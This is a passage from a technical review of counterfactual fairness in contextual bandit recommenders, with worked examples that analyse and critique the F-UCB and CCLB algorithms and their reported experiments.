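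Their slides also show why removing an effect from predicted rewards may not remove it from the recommendations. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from exam scores that depend on race. The majority's predictions are spread evenly from 3 to 4. Half of the minority's lie between 2 and 2.5, and the other half between 4.5 and 5. Both groups average 3.5, so race has no indirect effect on the average prediction. But if the university admits everyone above 3.75, it admits a quarter of the majority and half of the minority, so race has an effect of 0.25 on the decision. A recommender that shows an item whenever its predicted reward exceeds a cut-off can produce the same result.

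### When the data determine the gap

Without the equations, the platform has only records of what users did. In the standard graph, those records are enough to compute the direct effect. Bareinboim and Plecko's formula, in the notation used here, is

$$\sum_{w,m} \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid S{=}1, w, m] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid S{=}0, w, m]\big)\, P(m \mid S{=}0, w)\, P(w \mid S{=}0).$$

It compares the two groups at each combination of confounders and mediators, then averages the differences, weighting each by how common that combination is in the minority. On the training platform every difference is 0.2, so the average is too. However, a third of minority users have taken no courses, while every majority user has taken at least one. The platform has no data for estimating the first term for those minority users, so it has to extrapolate from the linear equation. Huh and colleagues prove that a bandit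 needs some coverage condition on the data to rule out failures of this kind.

Huang and colleagues need the reward a particular user would have had if their sensitive attribute were different. They can compute it if the attribute doesn't affect any of the user's other features. The counterfactual profile is then the actual profile with only the attribute changed, and they can estimate the reward from other users with that profile. The attribute may still affect the reward through events after the recommendation. In their test on email advertising, gender affects what users search for, which affects how well an advertisement fits. The test also assumes that gender has no effect on occupation, which is a strong assumption for a real labour market.

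If some features $b$ do descend from the attribute, the data give only bounds. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that the counterfactual reward lies between

$$\sum_z \min_b \mathbb{E}[R \mid s^*, b, \ldots]\, P(z \mid x, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_z \max_b \mathbb{E}[R \mid s^*, b, \ldots]\, P(z \mid x, a),$$

where $s^*$ is the other attribute value, $z$ stands for the events between recommendation and reward, and the dots stand for the user's remaining features. Since nobody knows what $b$ would have been, the bounds take the worst and best cases.

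For example, a minority user who has taken one course and did not grow up in the capital has a 0.4 chance of finishing a candidate course. Similar majority users have a 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 chance if they have taken one, two or three courses, respectively. The example has no intermediate events, so the sum over $z$ drops out and the counterfactual reward lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The gap is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4. The course passes at $\tau = 0.5$ and fails at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 0.25$ the bounds are inconclusive, and a cautious system would withhold the course. If the designer trusts the equation for $M$, the user's noise is 0, so they would have taken two courses as a member of the majority. The counterfactual reward is then 0.7 and the gap is 0.3, so the course fails at $\tau = 0.25$.

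The bounds also don't depend on how rare a value is. Even if only a few majority users had taken five courses, the upper bound would rise to 1.0 and the largest possible gap to 0.6.

Huang and colleagues' second experiment paired census records with YouTube videos and treated gender as the protected attribute. They set the reward to one fifth of the sum of age, income, ratings and views, plus noise, so gender can affect it only through another feature, most obviously income. If gender affects income, their theory gives only bounds on the counterfactual gap in reward. If it doesn't, the true gap is zero for every video. They nonetheless report thousands of gaps above 0.1 for a competing algorithm, without stating how they calculated them.

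### What the designer has to assume

Huang and colleagues assume that all the hidden variables are independent of each other, which rules out a hidden common cause of any two features. They also assume that the designer knows the probabilities of the intermediate events, $P(z \mid x, a)$, from the same background knowledge that produced the graph. A designer who knows these probabilities and which variables separate the reward from everything else doesn't need the rest of the graph. Chen and colleagues (2025) allow a hidden link between the attribute and the confounders but require the system to observe the confounders, leaving the unobserved case to future work. They also assume a logistic reward with features that the designer specifies in advance.

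The job platform from earlier violates the assumption about hidden causes, because a user's unrecorded interest in engineering affects both past clicks and the chance of clicking today. A method that uses the standard graph holds past clicks fixed and so measures a gap of 0.2 for the woman with three past clicks, whose true gap is zero. With $\tau = 0.1$, the system would withhold a fair advertisement. Collecting more clicks would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it.

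### When the graph is wrong or incomplete

For ten variables there are about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible causal graphs, according to Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. They tested how much an audit depends on the choice. They simulated 1,000 people with a two-valued attribute and two other features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and trained classifiers on those features alone. A causal discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs that fit the data, then ran on 100 resampled versions of the training set under different background assumptions. For each resulting graph they calculated what share of the people the classifier rejected would have had a positive decision under the other attribute value. These are the results for logistic regression:

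| Background assumption | Average share switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| Attribute precedes both features | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| Attribute does not affect $X_1$ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |
| Attribute does not affect $X_2$ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |

Every row uses the same data and classifier, but an auditor would judge the classifier unfair based on the second row and fair based on the third, each with a fairly narrow interval. Without background knowledge, the algorithm often cannot determine whether the attribute affects a feature or the feature affects the attribute. Where the arrow points into the attribute, changing the attribute has no downstream effect, which lowers the average and widens the interval.

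Valério and colleagues found a similar pattern in census records. Without assumptions, their audit pointed to no discrimination against women, but with high uncertainty. When they required sex, race, age and native country to precede the other variables, it showed bias against women with high confidence. They applied the same kind of restriction to 6,150 Florida court records. There, a classifier trained without race would have changed its prediction to "will reoffend" for 28.8% of the white defendants it had predicted would not reoffend, had they been black. These restrictions are easy to accept, since a criminal record can't change a person's race. But every graph they considered also excludes hidden confounders, so even a very narrow interval can be wrong.

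*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) addresses that weakness by computing the worst loss of fairness that a given amount of hidden confounding could cause. Even under heavy confounding, counterfactually fair predictors lost less fairness than ordinary ones, including those that omit the protected attribute. That is some reason to use an imperfect graph instead of none, although a predictor that loses less fairness may still be unfair. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Its upper bound on the direct effect subtracts the smallest plausible baseline reward from the largest plausible counterfactual reward. On the training platform, if confounding could shift each reward by 0.05 in either direction, the direct effect could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, and it would again be unclear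 whether it exceeds $\tau = 0.25$.

When the direction of some arrows is unclear, designers can also use the method in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), which predicts only from features that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute has no causes within the graph, the method achieves counterfactual fairness as well as if the whole graph were known. That assumption suits ethnicity or sex at birth better than religion or marital status. However, the method discards the information in every feature that the attribute affects. On the job platform, where past clicks are the only feature and gender affects them, the recommender would have nothing left to personalise with.

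Valério and colleagues also describe earlier work by Russell and colleagues, who trained a model to be approximately fair under several hand-written causal models at once. This approach suits a team that disagrees about the graph, provided that one of the candidate graphs is roughly right.

### The objection to "changing" race or gender

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the graph itself. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that an analyst can alter without changing the others. They argue that sex violates this assumption because many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. They compare it to Catholicism. One could draw arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and belief in the Pope's infallibility, but these help make the religion what it is. If all Catholics attended Saturday services at a synagogue instead,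 "Catholic" and its other effects would stay the same in the graph. In the Berkeley example, they argue that the association between men and mathematics is part of the social meaning of sex and is what makes discrimination a concern. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a group, to inform debate about which treatment of it is wrong.

The same argument applies to the training platform. If employers' habit of denying training to the minority is part of what minority status means in that society, then "a majority user with minority training" does not isolate one mechanism, and the split into 0.2 and 0.1 has no clear meaning. The objection is weaker against the total of 0.3, which can be computed without separating the paths, but computing it still requires treating ethnicity as separate from its consequences.

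Pearl replied to earlier critics of modularity that nobody needs a physical means of carrying out an intervention to reason about it. Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended the same broad position in their 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes". That position answers the complaint that no experimenter can assign someone a race, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's worry that the intervention would change the thing under study. They compare it to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and continuing to ask about the properties of water.

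In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) use theories of race to examine what it would mean to change a person's race in a counterfactual. Sceptics deny that races exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that historical events and relations of power created racial categories, so a person's race cannot simply be swapped while everything else about them stays the same. Of the views considered, only the one that treats race as a biological trait would allow the swap, and Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view as outdated and harmful. They also describe counterfactual fairness as assuming that a person's other features remain the same. This is inaccurate for Kusner and colleagues, whose counterfactual changes everything downstream of the attribute, but it fairly describes Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, which switches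 one entry in the profile.

Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, arguing that an experimenter can intervene on a particular aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this, arguing that people do not agree on what they perceive as race. They ask designers to state which conception of race they have adopted, whom they consulted and what they are holding fixed.

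The reply about perception leads to a concrete test for a recommender. The platform stores a value for gender or ethnicity, and an engineer can change it and see whether the recommendations change. This test requires no theory of race, but it is weak because it leaves unchanged the click history and earlier courses through which most of the influence may travel. A recommender that never reads the gender column passes automatically. The system that showed the woman with three past clicks the wrong advertisement passed for this reason. To catch that error, the designer has to estimate what her history would have been if she were a man, and the critics dispute whether that question has a definite answer.

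## Screening out unfair items in every round

Given a causal graph and a fairness threshold $\tau$, the most direct way to enforce reward-based counterfactual fairness is to check every item for each arriving user, discard any item that might exceed the threshold, and let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose among the rest. Huang and colleagues' F-UCB works this way. It extends their D-UCB algorithm, which uses the causal graph to learn faster but has no fairness rule. They designed F-UCB to respect the threshold in every round, including the early ones, when the system knows little about what users like.

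### Recommending as a soft intervention

The interventions described so far set a variable to a fixed value, such as setting a user's gender to male. Zhang, in *Causality-based Fair Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Making*, calls this a hard intervention and contrasts it with a soft one, which replaces a variable's equation with a new function of other variables. For example, a soft intervention could give longer study hours to students with less interest, instead of setting every student's study time to two hours.

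A recommender's policy is a soft intervention on the item, because it sets the item as a function of the user's profile. When the algorithm revises its policy after a click, it changes this function but not the users or their tastes. So it only has to learn the expected reward of each item for each kind of user. D-UCB and F-UCB always show a single item, so choosing a policy means choosing an item for each arriving user.

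### Pooling data with d-separation

Learning a separate click rate for every combination of user and item is wasteful. In Huang and colleagues' first experiment, on email advertising, a user has a gender, an age group and an occupation, each with two values. An email has one of three products, four purposes and three send times. The causal graph implies that many of the $8 \times 36 = 288$ combinations have the same click rate.

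In that graph, gender, age and occupation affect what the user searches for. The search query, the product and the purpose affect the email's "fitness" (how well it suits the user). Fitness affects the subject length, and fitness, product and purpose together affect the template. Clicks depend directly on fitness, template, subject length and send time.

The tool for finding which variables the system can ignore is d-separation. A set of variables $W$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them, following arrows in either direction. $W$ blocks a path if the path contains at least one of these patterns:

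- a variable $m$ in $W$ that passes an effect along (a chain, $i \to m \to j$) or causes both of its neighbours (a fork, $i \leftarrow m \to j$);
- a collider $i \to m \leftarrow j$, where neither $m$ nor anything downstream of $m$ is in $W$.

The email graph has a chain, a fork and a collider. Product → fitness → subject length is a chain, so once we know the fitness, the product gives no more information about the subject length. Template ← fitness → subject length is a fork, and knowing the fitness blocks that path too. Product → fitness ← search query is a collider. For a given user, we can't infer anything about the search query from the product we send. But if we learn that the email fits badly, the product becomes a clue to the query, so putting fitness in $W$ opens this path.

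Huang and colleagues look for the smallest set $W$ that d-separates the reward from all the other user and item features. In the email graph, $W$ consists of send time, fitness and template. Subject length also affects clicks, but $W$ can leave it out because subject length depends only on fitness. The three variables have $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations, or cells, so the system keeps 12 average click rates, one per cell, instead of 288. $|W|$ is the number of cells.

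### D-UCB

The system can't look up a user's cell in advance, because fitness and template take their values only after it has chosen the email. Let $z$ stand for the variables of this kind. The designer has to supply the probability of each $z$ for each user and item, and the estimated reward is then an average over the cells the user might land in:

$$\hat\mu_a = \sum_z \hat\mu_w\, P(z \mid x, a).$$

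Here $\hat\mu_w$ is the average reward so far in cell $w$. To get an upper confidence bound, D-UCB adds to each cell's average the radius

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N_w}},$$

where $N_w$ is the number of observations in the cell, counted as 1 if there are none. In the experiments, $\delta = 1/t^2$ in round $t$.

Suppose clicks on an advertisement depend only on whether it fits the user well. In round 1,000, the good-fit cell has 400 observations and a click rate of 0.5, and the poor-fit cell has 100 observations and a rate of 0.2. A woman arrives who has a 60% chance of a good fit. Her estimated chance of clicking is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. The confidence radii for the two cells are 0.263 and 0.526, which average 0.368 with the same weights, so the upper bound is 0.748. D-UCB computes this bound for every item and shows the item with the highest. It then records whether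 the user clicked and which cell the user was in. Because different items share cells, D-UCB also learns about items it has never shown.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$R(T) \le \sqrt{|W|\,T\log T}\,\log T + \sqrt{32\,|W|\,T\log(1/\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 1/T^2$, regret grows as $\sqrt{|W|\,T}$, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier algorithm, C-UCB, makes a cell for every combination of the reward's direct causes. These include subject length, which has four values, so C-UCB has 48 cells and its bound is twice as large.

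The bound shows how losses grow, but it is too loose to be useful for runs of the size they tried. For 12 cells and 5,000 rounds it is about 11,800, although a system with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than 5,000. The number of cells also multiplies with each added variable, as Chen and colleagues point out. Ten two-valued variables make 1,024 cells, and continuous variables make infinitely many, so the bound no longer applies.

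### F-UCB: adding the screen

F-UCB repeats the reward calculation for the same user with the other value of the protected attribute, $s^*$:

$$\hat\mu_{a,s^*} = \sum_z \hat\mu_{w^*}\, P(z \mid s^*, x \setminus s, a).$$

Here $x \setminus s$ is the user's profile without the attribute, and $w^*$ is the cell with the attribute switched. If gender is one of the variables in $W$, switching it moves the user to a different cell. Otherwise, switching it can only change the user's probability of being in each cell.

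The invented advertisement is of the latter type. Suppose a man with the same profile has an 80% chance of a good fit. His estimated chance of clicking is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.44$, so the estimated gap is 0.06. F-UCB then adds a width to allow for error in both estimates:

$$\text{upper bound on gap} = \hat\Delta + \sum_z \sqrt{\frac{8\log(1/\delta)}{N_w}}\; P(z \mid x, a).$$

This width is exactly twice the one for the reward. For the woman it is 0.736, which gives an upper bound of 0.796.

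Each round then has these steps:

1. Compute the upper bound on the reward and on the gap for every item.
2. Keep the items whose upper bound on the gap is at most $\tau$. Huang and colleagues call this the conservative fair policy subspace.
3. Show the item in this set with the highest upper bound on the reward.
4. Record the response and the cell, and update that cell's average.

F-UCB therefore uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of fairness. It rejects the hypothetical advertisement at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, although the estimated gap is only 0.06.

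### One round by hand

Suppose the system has much more data, there are three items, and $\tau = 0.2$.

| Item | Upper bound on reward | Estimated gap | Width | Upper bound on gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | rejected |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | kept |
| R | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | rejected |

D-UCB would show P, but F-UCB shows Q because it is the only item left after screening. F-UCB correctly rejects P, whose gap is at least 0.25 even after allowing for error. It also rejects R because the system has little data about it, though R is probably fair, since the best estimate is that the protected attribute makes almost no difference to its reward.

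R would pass if its width fell to 0.18 and its estimate stayed the same, which takes about 2.8 times as many observations. F-UCB doesn't show R while it is excluded, so the extra observations can only come from other items that share R's cells. If there are none, R stays excluded permanently. Huh and colleagues use the opposite rule, keeping every item until the data show that it is unfair. R's true gap could be anywhere from $-0.28$ to $0.32$, which overlaps the permitted range, so their rule would keep R and show it, at the risk that it is unfair.

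### What the safe policy does in the regret bound

The regret bound for F-UCB, measured against the best policy without the fairness constraint, is

$$R(T) \le \left(\frac{2}{\tau - \Delta_{\pi_0}} + 1\right) \cdot 2\sqrt{TL}\,\Big(\sqrt{2|W|} + 2\sqrt{L + \log 2}\Big),$$

where $L = \log(1/\delta_E)$ and $\delta_E$ is the probability that the bound fails. Everything after the first bracket grows with $\sqrt{|W|\,T}$, as for D-UCB. The first bracket is the price of the screen. It depends on a safe policy $\pi_0$, which satisfies the threshold in every round, and on $\Delta_{\pi_0}$, the largest gap that this policy ever has.

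At $\tau = 0.2$, the first bracket is 11 if the safe policy has no gap, 21 if its gap is 0.1, and 201 if its gap is 0.19. The bracket grows with this gap because the proof compares F-UCB's choice with a random mixture of the best policy and the safe one. While the widths are large, the mixture must be mostly the safe policy to stay under the threshold. A safe policy with a smaller gap leaves room for more of the best one.

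The bound doesn't quite cover the algorithm as Huang and colleagues describe it. F-UCB always shows a single item, so it cannot play a random mixture. The proof also multiplies the reward radius by $2/(\tau - \Delta_{\pi_0})$, which requires knowing the safe policy's gap, while the algorithm in the main text uses the ordinary radius. With 12 cells, $\tau = 0.2$, a safe policy with no gap and 95% confidence, the bound is about 23,500 for 5,000 rounds. It becomes informative only after about 111,000 rounds, when it drops below the number of rounds.

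### The empty set at the start

Huang and colleagues assume that a safe policy exists, but F-UCB never uses it. Its proof adapts work by Pacchiano and colleagues on bandits with linear constraints, in which the learner must know a safe action in advance. Pacchiano and colleagues call this requirement "absolutely necessary" for their problem. Chen and colleagues write that without a known safe action, it is unclear how any policy could be certified in early rounds.

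F-UCB rejects every item in round 2, and its instructions do not cover this case. In round 1, $\delta = 1$ and $\log(1/\delta) = 0$, so the width is zero and every item passes. In round 2, no cell has more than one observation, and the width is $\sqrt{8\log 4} \approx 3.3$ for every item, which exceeds the loosest threshold in the experiments, 0.5.

In Huh and colleagues' experiments, algorithms in this position fall back on picking an item at random. If F-UCB did the same, it would lose its guarantee in the rounds where the system has the least information.

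A better remedy is to show an item that the designer knows to be fair, such as the job platform's general advertisement, which everyone clicks 25% of the time. But showing it only adds data to its own cells. If the engineering advertisement uses other cells, the system could show the general one for years without certifying the engineering one. Chen and colleagues also doubt that designers can usually name such an item, because its fairness depends on rewards that nobody has measured yet. They limit the total violation over the whole run instead of guaranteeing fairness in each round.

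### The two experiments

Huang and colleagues ran both experiments for 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over five trials. In the email experiment, the protected attribute is gender, and the reward is one twelfth of the sum of template, fitness, subject length and send time, each coded as a small whole number, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They compared F-UCB with D-UCB, C-UCB and UCB, an ordinary upper confidence bound method that ignores the graph.

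| $\tau$ | F-UCB's regret | Unfair decisions: D-UCB | C-UCB | UCB | F-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 392.12 | 3,473 | 3,176 | 3,030 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 363.55 | 1,818 | 1,487 | 1,383 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 355.21 | 739 | 594 | 482 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 317.80 | 234 | 185 | 141 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 313.89 | 47 | 27 | 18 | 0 |

All three causal methods had lower regret than UCB, and D-UCB and F-UCB also beat C-UCB. At $\tau = 0.3$, F-UCB had lower regret than D-UCB for the first 2,000 rounds, after which D-UCB did better. Huang and colleagues suggest that the fair set may have contained many high-reward policies.

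The other experiment, Adult-Video, pairs census records with YouTube videos. Huang and colleagues took 10,000 people and used half of them to build the causal graph with Tetrad, a causal discovery program. The other half arrived one at a time as users. The experiment used 16 types of video and compared their method with Fair-LinUCB, which aims for equal group averages.

| $\tau$ | F-UCB's regret | Unfair decisions: Fair-LinUCB | F-UCB |
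|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 361.43 | 2,053 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 332.10 | 1,221 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 323.12 | 602 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 303.32 | 82 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 296.19 | 6 | 0 |

Fair-LinUCB's regret was about 250, lower than F-UCB's at every threshold. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the simulated reward being linear, as Fair-LinUCB assumes.

### How much data the screen needs

The zeros in the last column of each table are the main evidence for the guarantee. They are hard to reconcile with the width formula. Suppose an item's estimated gap is exactly zero, so that only the width stands between it and approval. By round 5,000, $\log(1/\delta) = 2\log 5{,}000 \approx 17$, and the item needs this many observations in its cell:

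| $\tau$ | With the stated width | With half the width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,600 | 3,400 |
| 0.2 | 3,400 | 850 |
| 0.3 | 1,500 | 380 |
| 0.4 | 850 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 140 |

At $\tau = 0.1$ the requirement is more than twice the length of the run. Because $\delta$ keeps shrinking over the rounds, no email could pass before about round 15,400, even if every user landed in the same cell. The F-UCB paper nonetheless reports regret for 5,000 rounds at this threshold, with no unfair decisions.

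The right-hand column is included because the proof in the appendix uses a smaller width, $\alpha_c\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta')/N}$, where $\delta'$ is the chance of a larger error and $\alpha_c = 1$. This is half the width in the main text. The appendix also allows the estimate to be wrong by twice the smaller width, so an item could pass with a true gap above $\tau$ even when every error stays within its limits. For yes-or-no clicks the smaller width would be sound, because such rewards vary less than the proof allows. It still requires 3,400 observations in a cell at $\tau = 0.1$, and 5,000 rounds spread evenly over 12 cells provide about 417 each.

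An even narrower width could explain how the experiments ran. The formula allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the simulated noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Matching the width to that noise would make it about ten times narrower and cut the requirement at $\tau = 0.1$ to about 136 observations. The appendix gives the probability tables and reward model for the simulations, but not the width Huang and colleagues used.

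The formula has two further faults, one that overstates the error and one that understates it. The first is that it treats the two reward estimates as independent. When the protected attribute is not in $W$, both estimates average the same cells with different weights, so most of the error cancels in their difference. For the invented advertisement, the difference between the man's and the woman's estimates is 0.2 times the difference between the two click rates. The error in the first difference is at most $0.2 \times (0.263 + 0.526) \approx 0.16$, far less than the stated 0.736. With the smaller figure, the advertisement would have passed at $\tau = 0.3$.

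When the protected attribute is in $W$, the width can be much too narrow, because it counts only the observations in the user's own cell. Suppose that by round 20,000 the system has shown an item to 9,000 men and 100 women with otherwise identical profiles, and the estimated gap is 0.05. At $\tau = 0.2$, the item passes for a man, whose width is 0.13, but fails for a woman, whose width is 1.26. Yet the gap and the uncertainty about it are the same for both, and most of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 observations of women. Adding the two radii gives a width of about 0.70 for either user. As written, F-UCB would show the item to men and withhold it from women, even though the data do not support certifying it as fair for men.

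### What counts as an unfair decision

The other methods' counts are as puzzling as F-UCB's zeros. In the email simulation, gender affects clicks only through the search query. According to the probability tables, switching a user's gender shifts the average query by at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. That changes the chance of each fitness value by at most $1.5/12 = 0.125$ and the expected reward by less than 0.02, so no email is unfair even at $\tau = 0.1$. Yet D-UCB has 3,473 unfair decisions at that threshold. The counts at $\tau = 0.5$ make even less sense, because expected rewards differ by at most 0.4 across all emails and users.

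In Adult-Video, $W$ consists of age, income, ratings and views. All four are set before the user responds, so there is no $z$ to average over. Because $W$ excludes sex, switching a user's sex leaves the user in the same cell. F-UCB's formula then subtracts a number from itself, so the estimated gap is exactly zero for every video in every round. If sex affects income, there can still be a small true gap. Income has two values and a weight of one fifth in the reward, so if the values are one unit apart, the gap cannot be more than 0.2. A gap that small can't account for Fair-LinUCB's 602 unfair decisions at $\tau = 0.3$, or its 6 at $\tau = 0.5$.

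Huang and colleagues don't define an unfair decision for these tables. They most likely counted a decision as unfair when the upper bound on its gap exceeded $\tau$. If so, F-UCB makes no unfair decisions by construction, since it shows only items that pass this test, and the other methods are penalized for showing items with little data, as any bandit must when it explores. In Adult-Video, the screen would amount to refusing any video whose cell has too few observations.

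Tightening $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised F-UCB's regret by 25% in the email experiment and 22% in Adult-Video. Every email was fair at every threshold, so the whole increase in the email experiment came from cautious screening that prevented no unfairness.

A rerun that counts true gaps, which are known exactly in a simulation, would show whether F-UCB meets its fairness guarantee. Chen and colleagues left F-UCB out of their experiments because its code was not available, and Huh and colleagues did not test it either.

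## Allowing some unfair choices while learning

Unlike F-UCB, the Constrained Causal Logistic Bandits (CCLB) algorithm from Chen and colleagues (2025) doesn't need a known fair item at the start. CCLB may show an unfair item in any round, but each unfair choice raises a penalty that makes the algorithm less likely to choose unfair items later.

### One weight per feature

F-UCB keeps a separate average reward for every combination of the relevant variables. CCLB instead assumes that the chance of a click is a logistic function of a weighted sum:

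$$r(x,a) = g\big(f(x,a)^\top \theta^*\big), \qquad g(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $f(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describe the user and the item, which the designer specifies, and $\theta^*$ is the unknown list of weights. The same weights apply to the counterfactual profile $x'$, so the gap is

$$\Delta(x,a) = g\big(f(x,a)^\top\theta^*\big) - g\big(f(x',a)^\top\theta^*\big).$$

The system never observes the second term but can compute it from any estimate of the weights. Every click also helps estimate rewards for all items and users.

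Because the curve is logistic, the gap depends on the user's weighted sum. Suppose the sum for a training course is 0.8 higher for members of the ethnic majority. A minority user with a sum of 0 has a 50% chance of finishing the course and would have a 69% chance as a member of the majority, a gap of 0.19. For a minority user with a sum of $-3$, the two chances are 4.7% and 10%, a gap of 0.05. At $\tau = 0.1$, the course is unfair to the first user but fair to the second, although ethnicity has the same weight for both.

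### The penalty and how it moves

In each round, CCLB takes these steps:

1. Fit the weights to all past responses by maximum likelihood. Call the result $\hat\theta_t$.
2. Build a confidence set of all weights that fit the data almost as well.
3. From this set, take the weights $\tilde\theta_t$ that give the highest possible reward to any item for this user.
4. Using $\tilde\theta_t$ to compute rewards $\tilde r$ and gaps $\tilde\Delta$, show the item with the highest penalised score, $\tilde r(x_t,a) - \lambda_t\big(|\tilde\Delta(x_t,a)| - \tau\big)$.
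5. Record the response and update the penalty $\lambda_t$, which starts at zero:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt T}\big(|\tilde\Delta(x_t,a_t)| - \tau\big), \quad \text{kept between } 0 \text{ and } \rho.$$

The penalty rises after the system recommends an item whose gap exceeds the threshold and falls after it recommends one whose gap is below it. This is a primal-dual method, in which the primal step chooses the item and the dual step adjusts the penalty. The designer sets the cap $\rho$.

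For the confidence set, let $L_t(\theta)$ be the total logistic loss, which measures how badly the weights $\theta$ fit the responses so far. The set contains every $\theta$ with

$$L_t(\theta) - L_t(\hat\theta_t) \le 10\,d\log\Big(\frac{St}{2d} + e\Big) + 2(e - 2 + S)\log\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $S$ is a known limit on the size of the weights and $\alpha$ is the chance that the true weights ever fall outside the set. Take four features, $S = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. After 10,000 rounds the right-hand side is about 384. If the system had shown one item to identical users in all those rounds and half had clicked, the set would still allow any click rate from 0.36 to 0.64. An ordinary 95% interval would run from 0.49 to 0.51. The set is this wide because it has to hold for all weights and all rounds at once.

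CCLB is optimistic only about reward. It computes the gap from the same weights that make the best-looking item look as good as possible, and it makes no allowance for error in the gap. An item with little data can therefore look fair when it isn't, whereas F-UCB would reject it.

### Two items, one user type

Suppose the system already knows the rewards and gaps of two items, so that only the penalty is in play, and $\tau = 0.2$.

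| Item | Reward | Gap | Gap minus $\tau$ | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (unfair) | 0.7 | 0.5 | $+0.3$ | $0.7 - 0.3\lambda$ |
| F (fair) | 0.6 | 0.1 | $-0.1$ | $0.6 + 0.1\lambda$ |

U has the higher score when $\lambda$ is below 0.25. For 10,000 rounds and a cap of $\rho = 20$, CCLB prescribes a step size of 0.2. With this step size, showing U raises the penalty by 0.06, and showing F lowers it by 0.02.

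| Round | Penalty before | Item shown | Penalty after | Signed total | Positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 to 0.18 | U each time | 0.24 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.24 | U | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.30 | F | 0.28 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.28 | F | 0.26 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.26 | F | 0.24 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.24 | U | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

From round 5 on, the system repeats a cycle of one U and three F for as long as it runs.

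The last two columns add up the violations in different ways. The signed violation is $\sum_t (|\Delta(x_t,a_t)| - \tau)$. Each round with F lowers it by 0.1, so three such rounds offset one U and the sum averages zero over the cycle. The positive violation is $\sum_t \max\{|\Delta(x_t,a_t)| - \tau,\, 0\}$, which counts fair rounds as zero and grows by 0.3 every fourth round. After 10,000 rounds, the system has shown U 2,503 times, the signed total is 1.2, and the positive total is about 751.

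Huh and colleagues point out that the proof of CCLB's bound uses the signed total. This is much harder to defend for fairness to individuals than for a budget, where money saved on Monday can pay for an overspend on Tuesday. Every fourth user in the example gets an item that would have been worth much more or much less to them under another value of the protected attribute, and treating the next three users fairly does not help that user.

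This cycle is consistent with how Chen and colleagues measure CCLB's regret, which is against the best randomised policy whose average gap is within the threshold. In the example, that policy shows U a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 0.625, and the cycle matches it exactly. A fair oracle that may only choose items within the threshold would always show F, for an average reward of 0.6. Measured against this oracle, the cycle has a regret of about $-250$ clicks over 10,000 rounds, because showing unfair items increases clicks.

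When the gaps are known, counting only the positive excess in both the score and the update would stop the cycle. F then scores 0.6 whatever the penalty is. After the system has shown U six times, the penalty is 0.36 and U's score is 0.592, so the system shows F from then on. The total positive excess stays at 1.8.

### What the bounds assume and promise

CCLB does not need to know a fair item in advance, but it does need one to exist. The formal requirement is Slater's condition, a standard assumption in constrained optimisation. It holds if some policy, possibly a randomised one, keeps the average gap at least a margin $\xi > 0$ below the threshold for every user who arrives:

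$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x_t)\,\big(|\Delta(x_t,a)| - \tau\big) \le -\xi \quad \text{in every round } t.$$

In the example, always showing F meets the condition with $\xi = 0.1$. The condition fails if even one user arrives for whom every item is over the threshold.

The designer doesn't need to know $\pi_0$ itself, but does need some idea of the margin $\xi$, because the bounds require a cap of $\rho \ge 2/\xi$. A gap can't be negative, so the margin is at most $\tau$. The cap must therefore be at least 10 at $\tau = 0.2$ and at least 200 at $\tau = 0.01$. F-UCB's regret bound has a nearly identical factor, so both methods have looser bounds when the fair policy only just meets the threshold.

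With probability at least $1-\alpha$, Chen and colleagues state that regret $R$ and total violation $V$ satisfy

$$R = \tilde O\big(\rho\, dS\sqrt T + \rho\, d^2S^2\kappa + \rho\sqrt T\big), \qquad V = \tilde O\big(dS\sqrt T + d^2S^2\kappa + \sqrt T\big),$$

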